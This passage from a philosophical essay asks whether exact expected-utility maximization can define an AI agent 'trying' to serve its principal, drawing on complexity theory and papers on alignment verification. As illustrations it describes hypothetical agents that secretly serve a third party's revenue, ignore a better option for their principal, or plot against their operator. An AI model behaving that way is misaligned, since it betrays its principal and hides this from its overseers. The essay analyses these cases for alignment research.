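Kwisthout and van Rooij show how to turn the sampling reply into a provable claim. Their agent looks for the explanation that is most probable in the largest number of possible worlds. Each world is one way of filling in the variables that the agent neither observes nor has to explain. The agent picks worlds at random, finds the best explanation in each, and takes a majority vote. If one of two candidates wins in 60 percent of worlds, a standard bound on sampling error shows that 150 samples are enough to find it with 95 percent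 confidence. But with 50 yes-or-no variables to fill in, one candidate might win by a single world out of 10¹⁵. The same bound then requires about 2 × 10³⁰ samples, so checking every world would be quicker.

Under a different sense of approximation, the agent only has to choose an explanation within some margin of the best. In a close vote, this takes far fewer samples than choosing the best one. An agent that accepts any explanation that wins in at least 49 percent of worlds needs only about 15,000 samples, however many variables there are.

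Kwisthout and van Rooij keep the stricter target but restrict the inputs. They prove that the vote is tractable if the network has low treewidth, each variable has few possible values, and the winning explanation rarely changes from one world to another. Finding the winner with certainty remains intractable even under these conditions, so tractability here requires both approximation and restricted inputs.

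### Acting "as if"

The economists' defense that people choose *as if* they were maximizing has a counterpart in cognitive science. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who defend Bayesian models of the mind, argue that people can behave well without calculating the best behavior, just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics.

Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, examine five things that "as if" could mean here and conclude that none of them avoids intractability. Three of the readings require the agent to produce the ideal output every time, by a physical process other than computation, by unconscious computation, or by retrieving answers that evolution or learning worked out in advance. No fast algorithm, conscious or not, can solve an NP-hard task. Van Rooij and colleagues find no evidence that physical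 systems do any better, and reject claims that soap bubbles or folding proteins efficiently solve NP-hard problems. Answers worked out in advance can't cover an unlimited range of new situations.

On the fourth reading, the agent uses a heuristic, a fast method whose output sometimes differs from the ideal one. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that a heuristic exactly computes a different function. If the ideal output for some input is "apples" and the heuristic's output is "oranges", the two theories make different predictions, and only one can describe the agent. Calling the heuristic an approximation adds nothing to a description of what it does unless there is a limit on how far the outputs can differ.

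The fifth reading includes such a limit, which makes it a real claim about approximation. But many intractable tasks are also intractable to approximate, so whoever makes the claim has to prove it for the task in question.

Van Rooij and colleagues do accept one version of "as if". Just as a bird flies well in ordinary weather but not in a violent storm, an agent may compute a tractable function that matches the ideal throughout its normal range of situations. Outside that range, the function must differ from the ideal on infinitely many inputs. If there were only finitely many exceptions, a program could store them in a table, and the ideal would be tractable too.

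Some process still has to produce an agent whose shortcuts suit its situations. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three proposals for making cognition tractable, including one on which people choose from a toolbox of simple heuristics. They argue that each proposal only moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution. For an AI agent, the problem would move to the training process.

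### When does one computation approximate another?

Running a similar process is the least demanding of the five senses and the hardest to make precise. In *Approximating Bayes?* (2025), Levy asks what it means to say a mind approximates one computation by executing another, and finds problems with three interpretations. He argues that these problems weaken both one of the main reasons for the Bayesian approach and its practice of starting from an ideal solution and working down to the mechanism.

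His earlier paper on Bayesian models suggests that when people use the word "approximation" properly, at least one of two conditions usually holds:

- An agent is attempting to solve a problem in a way that falls short of the correct solution but is worth the savings.
- The method comes close to the correct solution under well-specified conditions.

A physicist who simulates the orbits of several planets usually chooses, deliberately, a method that needs less computation, and expects it to be reasonably accurate. Levy argues that in most models of the mind, the person doesn't deliberately choose such a method, and the handful of samples used is far fewer than any physicist would accept. He thinks cognitive scientists slide from "our model uses an approximation algorithm" to "the mind approximates Bayesian inference".

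A process can resemble Bayesian reasoning and still produce incoherent beliefs. In one experiment Levy describes, participants judged it more probable that a tower would collapse *and* its red bricks would land in front of the blue ones than that it would collapse at all, which breaks the laws of probability. Defenders of the sampling model explained the error by supposing that people simulate only part of the scene.

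Levy's conditions pose a problem for defining trying as approximate maximization. If approximating means attempting to solve a problem using few resources, the definition is circular, because attempting means trying. The definition therefore has to rely on closeness to the correct solution under stated conditions.

One can instead make a claim about the process itself. Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, suggest testing the hypothesis that people explicitly use Bayes' rule to reason, which experiments could show to be false. But even confirming that the processes are similar wouldn't guarantee good results. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012), in *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*, note that a method that improves its explanation step by step can get stuck on one that is arbitrarily far from the best. This is unlikely when the possible causes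 are mostly independent, but not when many of them interact.

### What the phrase has to specify

Whether an agent can maximize approximately depends on the task and on what "approximately" means. In the table below, "quickly" means in polynomial time, and the results that rule out quick approximation rely on the usual unproved assumptions of complexity theory.

| Sense | Attainable for | Not attainable in general for |
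|---|---|---|
| Within an additive margin | Discounted planning with hidden states, given enough time | Undiscounted planning with no deadline, given any amount of time |
| Within a factor | Choosing among goods with diminishing returns (half of the best, quickly) | Planning with hidden states and a fixed deadline, quickly |
| Success with high probability | Estimating a probability without evidence, quickly | Estimating a probability given evidence, quickly |
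| Usually the same act | Choosing on evidence from a network that is nearly a tree, quickly | Choosing on encrypted evidence, quickly |
| A similar process | Any task, since it promises nothing about the result | No theorem here applies |

A claim about value also needs a scale. Changing the zero of the utility scale changes the factor that an agent achieves, as with Liu's thresholds, and changing the unit changes the size of an additive margin. One way to avoid both problems is to measure how much of the possible improvement over some baseline the agent achieves:

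$$\frac{V(\pi)-V_0}{V^*-V_0}$$

Here V₀ is the value of the baseline, such as doing nothing. If the best policy scores 100, the agent scores 98 and doing nothing scores 97, the agent has achieved 98 percent of the best score but only a third of the possible improvement over that baseline.

Someone who says that an agent approximately maximizes must therefore state what has to be close to the ideal, how close, and on what scale. They must also state which situations the guarantee covers and whether it holds in all of them or only on average. They need a time limit too, because a program can approach an ε-optimal version of AIXI without ever determining when to act. If the resulting task is still intractable, Kwisthout and van Rooij would also require a restriction on the inputs, a proof that the restriction makes the task tractable, and evidence that real situations satisfy it.

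For the office robots, a complete claim might be that a robot achieves at least 95 percent of the possible improvement over doing nothing, on an average year's mail at this office, with at most a second of computing per letter. If both robots are fast enough, only Robot B meets this standard. If the standard were instead to handle 95 percent of letters in the best way, only Robot A would meet it.

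Neither standard covers a robot that moves to an office with very different mail. This gap may be acceptable in a measure of performance, but it is serious in a definition of trying, because the robot could perform badly in the new office and still be trying.

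## Checking whether an agent maximizes

Checking that an act maximizes expected utility can be as hard as planning, even for an observer who knows the agent's beliefs, the principal's utility and every option. In other problems, checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, anyone can quickly confirm that a given assignment makes a formula true. A standard that no agent can always meet might still work as a test if an observer, with more time and faster computers than the agent had, could determine afterwards whether any alternative had a higher expected utility.

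### Judging a single move

We can add a choice before any hard planning problem, where the agent either accepts a sure payoff of v and stops or declines it and faces the problem. Accepting is correct exactly when no policy for the problem has an expected utility above v. Even if the agent chose by tossing a coin, judging whether it was right to accept is therefore as hard as deciding whether some policy exceeds v, which is the threshold question in the planning theorems.

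We can build an example from a proof in Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. As in the earlier game, chance selects one clause of a formula, but now the agent's plan can't react to the selection. Suppose the formula has 400 clauses. If it can be made true, some plan is certain to reach the goal. Otherwise, every plan reaches the goal with probability at most 1 − 1/400, or 0.9975. Now let the goal be worth 1 and offer the agent a sure 0.999 instead. Accepting is correct exactly when the formula can't be made true, so an observer has to solve an NP-complete problem to judge the agent's choice.

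Lusena and colleagues chain many rounds together, which turns a loss of 0.001, small enough for an observer to ignore, into a large one. The chain keeps the problem's value at 1 if the formula can be made true and lowers it almost to zero if it can't. If the sure payoff is 0.5, the wrong move then loses the agent about half of everything it could gain.

When the agent can use observations, deciding whether its first move maximizes expected utility is PSPACE-hard if there is a fixed deadline and undecidable if there isn't. Allowing small losses doesn't remove the difficulty. If the agent can either take a guaranteed utility of 0.5 or enter the counter-machine world, where its best chance of success is either above 0.99 or at most 0.01, the wrong choice loses at least 0.49 in expected utility. An observer who accepts any loss up to 0.4 therefore still can't always tell whether the agent chose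 well.

Such judgments would also reveal how much a problem is worth. If its value is between 0 and 1, the observer can ask about a sure payoff of 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten judgments narrow the value to a range of less than 0.001.

### Evaluating a plan and certifying it

Finding out how good a plan is can be much easier than finding out whether it is the best. Littman and colleagues distinguish plan evaluation, which is deciding whether a given plan reaches the goal with probability above a threshold θ, from plan existence, which is deciding whether any plan of a given size does.

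Certifying a plan means showing that no other plan of its size is better. The sure payoff connects this to plan existence. If we give the agent an extra first action that leads to the goal with probability θ, taking that action is the best plan exactly when no plan for the original problem reaches the goal with probability greater than θ. The last column of the table follows from this argument, and the other two columns contain results from Littman and colleagues.

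| Description of the world | Does this plan beat θ? | Does any plan of this size beat θ? | Is this plan the best of its size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of all states | PL-complete | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Compact, for plans without loops | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete | coNP^PP-complete |
| Compact, for plans with loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

PL is a class of problems within P that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly. coNP is the class of problems whose *no* answers have short certificates.

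If the states are listed in a table, one can evaluate a plan by pairing each state with each step of the plan and calculating how probability moves between the pairs. A robot with 20 states and a 50-step plan has only 1,000 pairs. If the states are described compactly, evaluating even a one-action plan is hard, because that action can test a formula on a random assignment, as in the belief networks.

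These results assume that the agent sees the state but that its plan may be too small to use everything it sees. If the states are listed in a table and the plan can specify a separate action for each one, finding the best plan means solving an MDP, which is tractable. Littman and colleagues say that their results carry over to hidden states, because the plans they study don't have to use the full state.

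### Why a shortfall is easier to prove

Littman and colleagues use a sand castle as an example of a planning problem. Digging a moat works with probability 1/2. Building the castle works with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't, and a failed attempt destroys the moat half the time. Suppose an agent has three steps and plans to dig twice and then build, which succeeds with probability 0.4375. An observer can prove that this isn't the best plan by calculating that digging once and then building twice succeeds with probability 0.5625.

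That plan isn't the best either. Building three times without a moat succeeds with probability 0.578, and one better plan is enough to show that a plan isn't optimal. Proving that nothing beats this new plan requires ruling out every alternative, most simply by evaluating all eight lists of three actions. With 30 steps, there would be about a billion lists. A cleverer method may handle a world as simple as this one. But if every optimal plan in the first row of the table had a short proof of its optimality, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

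Optimality sometimes has a short proof. A plan that keeps building until the castle stands eventually succeeds with probability 1, and no plan can do better. When the agent sees the state and can store an action for every state, the values from the linear program for MDPs also serve as a proof. Any values that satisfy the program's inequalities are upper limits on what any policy can achieve. For the 20-state robot, an observer therefore needs to check only that the values satisfy 100 inequalities and that the policy achieves those values.

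When plans are hard to evaluate, even a better plan may not be usable as proof that the agent fell short of the maximum. In the second row of the table, simulation can still help. About 3,000 runs of each plan are enough to estimate the difference between their chances of success to within 0.05, with 95 percent confidence. This is precise enough to clearly detect a difference of 0.2, but not one of 10⁻²⁰. In the third row, simulation may also take too long, because a loop may run for exponentially many steps.

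Proving a choice correct is hardest, compared with proving it mistaken, when there is no deadline. A search through longer and longer plans will eventually prove that accepting the sure payoff was a mistake, if it was one, but no method can prove accepting correct in every case where it was.

### Claims that nobody can verify alignment

Several recent papers claim that verifying alignment is intractable or undecidable. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) rely on Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's input-output behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *No Certificate for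 Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines Rice's theorem with results on neural networks, and *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses a reduction from logical formulas.

| Paper | What counts as aligned | Claim about verification |
|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | A judge function accepts the output for every input | Undecidable for arbitrary programs |
| Yao | No input leads to a harmful output | coNP-complete |
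| Agarwal | A score based on input-output behavior is high enough | NP-hard for feedforward networks, undecidable for Turing-complete systems |
| Gumbau Mezquita | The input-output behavior belongs to a chosen set, which can be any set | Undecidable for arbitrary programs |

None of these definitions involves expected utility or comparing a policy with its alternatives. Rice's theorem also applies to whether a program ever outputs the letter X, an example from Melo and colleagues. These papers therefore show how hard it is to predict everything a program will do. But in the problem with the sure payoff, the agent can be a one-line program that always accepts, so the observer knows exactly what it will do and still can't tell whether that is optimal.

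The difference matters for the remedy Melo and colleagues propose. They run the judge function on each output of a system that always halts, and replace any output it rejects with one it accepts. This guarantees alignment in their sense if someone can write the judge as a program. A judge that accepted only optimal acts would have to solve the planning problem first.

Rice's theorem applies to exact maximization when some program achieves it. With a fixed deadline, a slow program can always find the best policy, so no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program always finds it. Without a deadline, no program always chooses optimally, so a verifier that answers "no" about every program is always right, but whether a single move is optimal remains undecidable.

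Some of the claims are also weaker than they sound. Agarwal argues that a fast verifier can't certify all aligned systems without also certifying some misaligned ones, because it can try only finitely many inputs. The proof assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs. In Agarwal's example, a classifier outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Testing can't distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06 unless some input falls between them, but a verifier that can read the threshold only has to compare it with 0.05. Agarwal also notes that deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision aren't strictly Turing-complete, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to them.

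Yao's theorem that verification is hard requires an error tolerance below the smallest possible nonzero error rate, which is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for a system with 100 yes-or-no inputs. This amounts to tolerating no errors, although Yao states that verification stays hard even if one tolerates some. About 3 billion random tests are enough to detect an error rate of one in a billion with 95 percent confidence, if the tests resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Like optimality, safety in Yao's result is a claim about every input, so one harmful output disproves it.

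Melo and colleagues acknowledge that alignment in their sense is decidable for a network that always halts, because one can check all 2^L inputs of L bits, though this quickly becomes intractable as L grows. Gumbau Mezquita replies that such a check covers only one fixed system, and that no algorithm can always determine whether a property will survive when a system rewrites its own code. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites Agarwal and Yao to support the view that general guarantees are unavailable, but points out that worst-case results don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

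### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

An observer usually has to infer what an agent believes from its behavior. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much an observer can work out by assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. In their basic setting, the agent has a causal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of its acts in its training environment. The observer knows those effects and the agent's utility function, but not its model, and tries to determine which acts the agent would not choose in a new environment.

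Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI then meets patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. Two causal models fit the training data equally well:

| Chance of success with the second drug | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
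|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An exact maximizer chooses treatment 1 if it believes the first model and treatment 0 if it believes the second. Patients whose blood pressure is naturally good may differ from the others in hidden ways, so the training data don't show what happens when a drug changes a patient's blood pressure. Across all models that fit the data, treatment 1's advantage ranges from −0.4 to 0.8. Whichever treatment the AI chooses, the observer can't show that it failed to maximize.

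More relevant data can make the test informative. Suppose 90 percent of patients in training had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1, by Bellot and colleagues' formula, would then be

$$0.9 + 0.45 - 1 = 0.35$$

where 0.9 is the share of all patients who have good blood pressure and recover with treatment 1, and 0.45 is the share who have it and don't recover with treatment 0. An exact maximizer would never choose treatment 0 here, whichever of the possible models it believed.

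If the agent maximizes only approximately, the observer can rule out an act only when its smallest possible disadvantage exceeds the agent's margin of error λ. Choosing treatment 0 would still show that the agent isn't an approximate maximizer if the margin were 0.1, but not if it were 0.4. A wider margin is easier for an agent to meet, but fewer choices would count as failures.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the agent learns that something about blood pressure will change, but the change is unspecified, the observer can't rule out any act, however much training data there is. The agent also may not pursue the utility that the observer measures. Suppose it pursues its own idea of health, and the observer knows only that at least 90 percent of the patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the agent's. In the original example, the possible advantage of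 treatment 1 then ranges from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, it ranges from −1 to 1, as it would with no data.

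## Whether an unreachable ideal can still define trying

An agent cannot always find the act that maximizes expected utility, and an observer cannot always recognize it. Neither fact shows by itself that exact maximization is the wrong definition of trying. Nobody has ever drawn a perfect circle, yet the geometric definition of a circle is a good one. The case against the definition needs three premises:

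1. A definition of trying should count at least some agent that people could build as trying to do what its principal wants.
2. Every agent that people could build has limited computation.
3. No agent with limited computation maximizes exactly across the whole class of problems that a general standard covers.

If all three are true, exact maximization can't be the definition, because no agent that people could build would meet it.

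Hardly anyone disputes the premise that real agents have limited computation, though the other two premises are more open to challenge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* credits the philosopher Christopher Cherniak with the phrase "finitary predicament" for the situation of any agent with a body. In one of his examples, checking 140 independent beliefs for consistency takes about 1.4 × 10⁴² steps, which would take an extremely fast supercomputer 20 billion years. The encyclopedia describes these steps as comparisons of pairs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. The larger number is about 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to assign true or false to the 140 beliefs.

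### One finite problem or all of them

Every finite problem has an exactly optimal policy that fits in a finite table. For the robot with the mail sensor, the table has two lines, and no theorem prevents a robot from following it. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) surveys hardness and undecidability results about whole classes of problems and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". These results rule out a machine that solves every problem in a class, but not one that acts perfectly in a single office.

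A defender of exact maximization can go further and argue that a real robot's whole life is one finite problem, because the robot has a finite life and finitely many possible sensor readings. A finite table could then list the best decision for every sequence of readings. If the robot gets one of two readings before each of 1,000 decisions, the table has about 2 × 10³⁰¹ entries. The universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could store the table, but a short program might make the same choices. The result on precomputation makes it likely that some families of problems have no such programs, but it doesn't rule out a short program for a particular robot's life. So there could be a small robot that never departs from exact maximization.

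That possibility doesn't help much, because an agent that takes requests needs a general method. Suppose the principal can give it any formula with 100 variables and 400 three-variable clauses, and ask for an assignment that makes the formula true. There are about 10¹⁵⁷⁶ such formulas, and the designer doesn't know which ones will come up.

A table can also be right by luck, and so can a stone, which always stays where it is. In the mailbox example without a sensor, staying is the best choice, so the stone does what an exact maximizer would do. If making the best choice in one problem were enough to count as trying, the stone would be trying to serve the principal. Exact maximization seemed a plausible definition of trying because it covered many situations. An agent that responded perfectly to every change in its principal's wants would seem to be guided by them.

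### Hard cases and typical cases

A general method that fails in the worst case could still succeed nearly always, because the hard instances may be rare. AI systems in 2026 do well on many tasks that are intractable or undecidable in general. ChatGPT, for example, helped prove the theorem on decodable POMDPs, even though no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Such successes don't contradict the worst-case theorems, because they cover only some instances.

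Machine learning has the same gap between theory and practice. Stenseke notes that if a flat boundary can perfectly separate two kinds of data points, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. If none can, finding the boundary with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. Yet engineers routinely fit useful boundaries to noisy data. Stenseke finds the hardness results less surprising than the lack of a rigorous explanation for why some learning systems work so well.

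Average-case evidence would show how often an agent succeeds, but only for a stated distribution of situations. Stenseke illustrates why with a program that predicts sun or rain for three days. Whatever the program predicts, it gets all three days right in one of the eight possible sequences, two days right in three sequences, one day right in three, and no days right in one. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every program is wrong half the time on average. A program does better only if the weather has patterns that suit it, so the claim that an agent usually maximizes expected utility is partly a claim about its surroundings.

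Once the source is fixed, random tests can support the claim. Stenseke describes a standard result from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Suppose a designer picks a policy from a list of |H| candidates because it made the right choice in n random situations. With confidence 1 − δ, it errs in at most a share ε of situations from the same source if

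$$n \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

For policies described in 1,000 bits, an error rate of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, that takes about 69,600 situations. But the designer has to know the right choice in each one, and nobody knows the right choice in the hardest situations. The designer can construct hard problems with known answers, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors, but these may not resemble the problems the agent will meet.

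Average-case results can also show that an agent's task is hard. A cipher would be useless if it protected only a few rare messages, so cryptographers rely on problems they believe are hard in nearly every case. Stenseke cites a 1994 proof by Michael Kearns and Valiant that, if some widely used cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can learn every logical formula of polynomial size from examples. Nobody knows how to derive this from P ≠ NP alone.

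If trying means exact maximization, an agent that fails to maximize in only one situation in a billion isn't trying, because exact maximization covers every situation. We could relax the definition to forgive rare failures. But then an agent that moved somewhere with more encrypted messages might fail too often to count as trying, even though the agent itself hadn't changed. Hard cases therefore count against the definition even if they are rare, because an agent can meet one and still be trying.

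### A standard that nobody meets

Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. A utilitarian can hold that the right act is the one that does the most good, and still advise people to follow simple rules because those who calculate every consequence do less good. Stenseke points out that an agent who judges her acts by one theory might do better by that theory if she followed another. Similarly, Camara's greedy agent serves its principal well without maximizing any continuous utility function.

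A defender can therefore keep exact maximization as the criterion and let agents use whatever procedure works. The theorems don't rule out this reply. Liu, for example, keeps the prior, utility function and Bayesian objective unchanged and asks only whether an algorithm can carry out that objective. An order of fruit worth 90 is better than one worth 70, whether or not anyone can find the best order.

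This defense justifies using expected utility to rank acts, but a definition of trying has to separate agents that are trying from agents that aren't. A ranking can't do that without a cutoff, and if only the top-ranked act counts, no agent that people could build is trying.

The ranking also gives little guidance to an agent that can't compute it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) argues that in some problems Bayesian decision theory has no recommendation for realistic reasoners. A defender can answer that a criterion of rightness isn't meant to advise anyone.

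Philosophers who study rational belief face a similar objection. If everyone fails to meet the ideal, careful thinkers and conspiracy theorists are all irrational, and the ideal seems pointless. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* answers it with a comparison to library rules. Patrons must return books on time, pay the fine if a book is late, and answer the collection agency's calls if they haven't paid. A patron with an overdue book can no longer comply perfectly, but the later rules still apply to her.

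On this account, what someone ought to do is the best thing possible given the circumstances, and speakers differ in which circumstances they hold fixed. Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6:00, and at 5:40 she is an hour away. She ought to return them by 6:00, but given where she is, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true because only the second holds her location fixed.

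What a robot ought to do can also depend on whether we take its limits into account. Suppose it can choose a hard job, worth 100 if it plans perfectly and nothing otherwise, or an easy job worth 60. If we ignore its limits, it ought to take the hard job. But if it succeeds at hard jobs only three times in ten, the hard job is worth 30 on average, and it ought to take the easy one. A robot that copied an exact maximizer's first move would therefore do worse on average than one that took the easy job. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* likewise warns that coming closer to an ideal isn't always an improvement, and argues that the ideal rules for belief determine only what ranks highest.

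We could then say that an agent is trying if it does the best it can, given its limits. But whether it does its best depends on which limits we hold fixed. If we hold none fixed, no real agent does its best. If we hold everything about the agent fixed, including its program, it always does its best, because it can only do what it does. A useful definition has to fix some limits but not others, and *Why Ideal Epistemology?* argues that no choice is privileged. Any such choice replaces exact maximization with a different standard.

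One could still treat exact maximization as a first approximation and add computational limits later, as physicists do with friction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the objection that philosophers often treat their ideal as the final theory instead. Adding computational limits also changes more than the details, since it can change the judgment of an agent from "not trying" to "trying as hard as it can".

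### "Ought" and "can"

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't. In *Bayesian reasoning isn't our duty*, Pruss (2022) applies this to belief, arguing that most people can't do Bayesian reasoning correctly, so it isn't how they ought to reason. He considers the reply that the principle covers only voluntary activity, since an eye, for instance, ought to transmit visual information even if it is blind. Pruss still finds it implausible that humans ought to reason in a way that nobody could until recently and that only a few can now, in limited cases.

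*Why Ideal Epistemology?* points out, however, that we call some beliefs irrational even when the people who hold them seem unable to form the right ones. People with somatoparaphrenia, for example, are convinced that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else, and no proof changes their minds. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* considers models of human thought with strict limits on computation. The models' behavior is nowhere near optimal by the Bayesian ideal, and the paper questions why that ideal should set the norms for such agents.

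The argument against exact maximization doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because its claim that some agent we could build should count as trying is about what "trying" means, not about anyone's duties. Trying also doesn't require a reachable goal. Mathematicians tried for centuries to square the circle with ruler and compass, until Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it can't be done. An agent can likewise try to find the best policy for its principal even when no algorithm can find it.

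Exact maximization can't describe an agent that tries to make the best choice but can't find it, because by that standard an agent counts as trying only if it makes the best choice. We could instead say that the agent must *try* to maximize expected utility, which is closer to the truth but leaves "trying" undefined.

### Two agents that fall equally short

People often apply an ideal to real agents by judging how close they come to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, for example, that a thoughtful adult is more rational than a young child because the adult checks more beliefs for consistency. But closeness can't be the test of whether an agent is trying, because two agents can come equally close for different reasons.

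Suppose a principal wants as many of 100 kinds of fruit as possible to arrive, and each kind has two suppliers. Two agents with the same beliefs each have one second to choose an order, and the best order is worth 100 to the principal. The first agent searches for a good order for the principal, runs out of time, and settles for one worth 70. The second searches for the order that earns the most money for a shop that secretly pays the agent's developer, and happens to choose the same one. The first agent is trying to do what its principal wants and the second isn't, but by the expected-utility formula neither is trying, and a ranking of their choices rates them equally.

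The difference can appear when the situation changes:

| | Searches for the principal's good | Searches for the shop's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One second to choose | 70 | 70 |
| One hour to choose | 90 | 55 |
| One second, plus a note describing an order worth 80 | 80 | 70 |

The numbers are illustrative and give each order's value to the principal. With more time, the second agent finds orders that are better for the shop and worse for the principal. It ignores the note because the order described there would earn the shop less.

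Stenseke sees the same problem in ethics. If a moral theory requires unrealistic amounts of computation, we can't tell whether a harmful act was a failure of competence or a moral wrong. Stenseke's Moral Tractability Thesis holds, among other things, that a theory meant to guide action should set only problems that are tractable for the agents it guides. If a demand was fair and the agent had the resources it needed, such as time and knowledge, we have grounds to hold the agent responsible for failing. The note creates such a case. Checking that the new order is better for the principal takes almost no computation, so a lack of time no longer explains why the second agent rejects it.

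Christiano makes a similar distinction. An AI that does something terrible because it misunderstands a moral question may still be trying to do what its operator wants. But an AI that secretly plots against its operator isn't trying to do that, since it hides the plot because it knows the operator would object.

### Doing well with unlimited computation

Since more time can separate the two fruit agents, we might define trying by what an agent would do with all the time it could use. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has often questioned Christiano's approach to alignment, suggested such a definition to him in 2018. An AI would be "X% aligned" if, in the limit of infinite computing power, it would achieve X percent of the greatest value physically possible. Unlike exact maximization, this definition does not penalize mistakes that come only from a lack of computing power. If the first fruit agent's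 search would eventually find the best order, that agent would score 100 percent, while the second would score less.

Christiano first objected that the achievable value depends on many things besides alignment, such as competition with others and the risk of accidents in physics experiments. An AI with infinite computing power could avoid most of these dangers, so the definition would test how well a design handles an unrealistic problem. Dai replied that he was trying to capture Christiano's own informal definition, and that once they agreed on what alignment means without computational limits, they could define a "feasible" version.

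Christiano then made the more basic objection that the definition describes an agent with infinite computation and implies nothing about what happens when we run it in the real world. He was willing to call the property "asymptotic" alignment but wanted to reserve "aligned" for systems as people actually run them.

A simple program shows that he was right to separate the two. If its computing budget is below 10⁴⁰ steps, it maximizes the shop's revenue. Otherwise, it examines every possible order and picks the best one for the principal. This program gets a perfect score on the test, but on any real computer it maximizes the shop's revenue. If we swap the two goals, the program fails the test even though it pursues the principal's goal on every real computer.

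A program that performs perfectly with unlimited computing can perform badly with less, even if it is honest. Suppose a planner has 100 two-way choices to make about a fruit order, and it checks all 2¹⁰⁰ possible orders, changing the last choices first. At a billion orders per second, it would finish in about 40 trillion years. If the principal stops it after one second, it will have varied only about the last 30 choices. Limit-computable agents can also perform badly when stopped early.

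A program has "calculative rationality" if it would act perfectly rationally when run infinitely fast. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* doubts, without claiming a proof, that simple designs of this kind are a good starting point for agents that make the best use of real machines. It also questions whether AI researchers would have pursued calculative rationality if they had known about the intractability results from the start.

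### What would the agent do with more?

A program often doesn't specify how it would use extra computation. A neural network that performs a fixed number of operations gives the same answer on a faster processor, only sooner. To get a different answer, someone has to change the system, for example by training a larger network, letting the network reason for longer, or generating many answers and choosing among them. Each change produces a different agent, and these agents may have different goals. For undiscounted planning with no deadline, no finite amount of computation is enough in every case, so the definition would also need a machine that can complete infinitely many steps.

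Extra computing can make an agent worse. Suppose an agent draws random plans and carries out the one that a learned scoring program rates highest. The scores are reliable except for one plan in a million, which is harmful but gets the top score. The agent has about a 0.01 percent chance of drawing a harmful plan if it draws 100, but if it draws ten million, it is almost certain to draw one and carry it out. This agent fails the unlimited-computation test, although it nearly always serves its principal in ordinary use. Another designer could use the extra computing to check the scores and get an agent that passes.

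Comparing an agent to its ideal counterpart raises a further problem, which Daoust's *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* identifies for beliefs. A fair comparison requires both to have the same relevant evidence, but in some cases the counterpart can't have it. The robot choosing between the hard job and the easy job may have a log showing that it ran out of time on seven of its last ten hard jobs. A version with unlimited computation never runs out of time, so it has no such log. It would take the hard job, while the real robot serves its principal better by taking the easy one.

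## Definitions for agents with limited computation, and what each gives up

Exact maximization makes five demands on an agent at once:

- It chooses the best act, so that no alternative has a higher expected utility.
- It does this in every situation it could meet.
- It does this in any world, however complicated.
- Its choices are coherent, meaning that they all maximize the same utility function.
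- One finite procedure produces all of its choices.

The theorems rule out meeting all five demands at once, but an agent can often meet most of them by giving up one. AIXI gives up the demand for a finite procedure. Camara's greedy agent gives up coherence and serves its principal better as a result. Researchers have proposed several definitions that agents with limited computation might meet, and each drops or weakens at least one of the demands.

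### Good enough instead of best

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon suggested that people look for a good enough option rather than the best one, which became known as satisficing. A satisficing agent has an aspiration level A, examines options one at a time, and takes the first whose expected utility is at least A.

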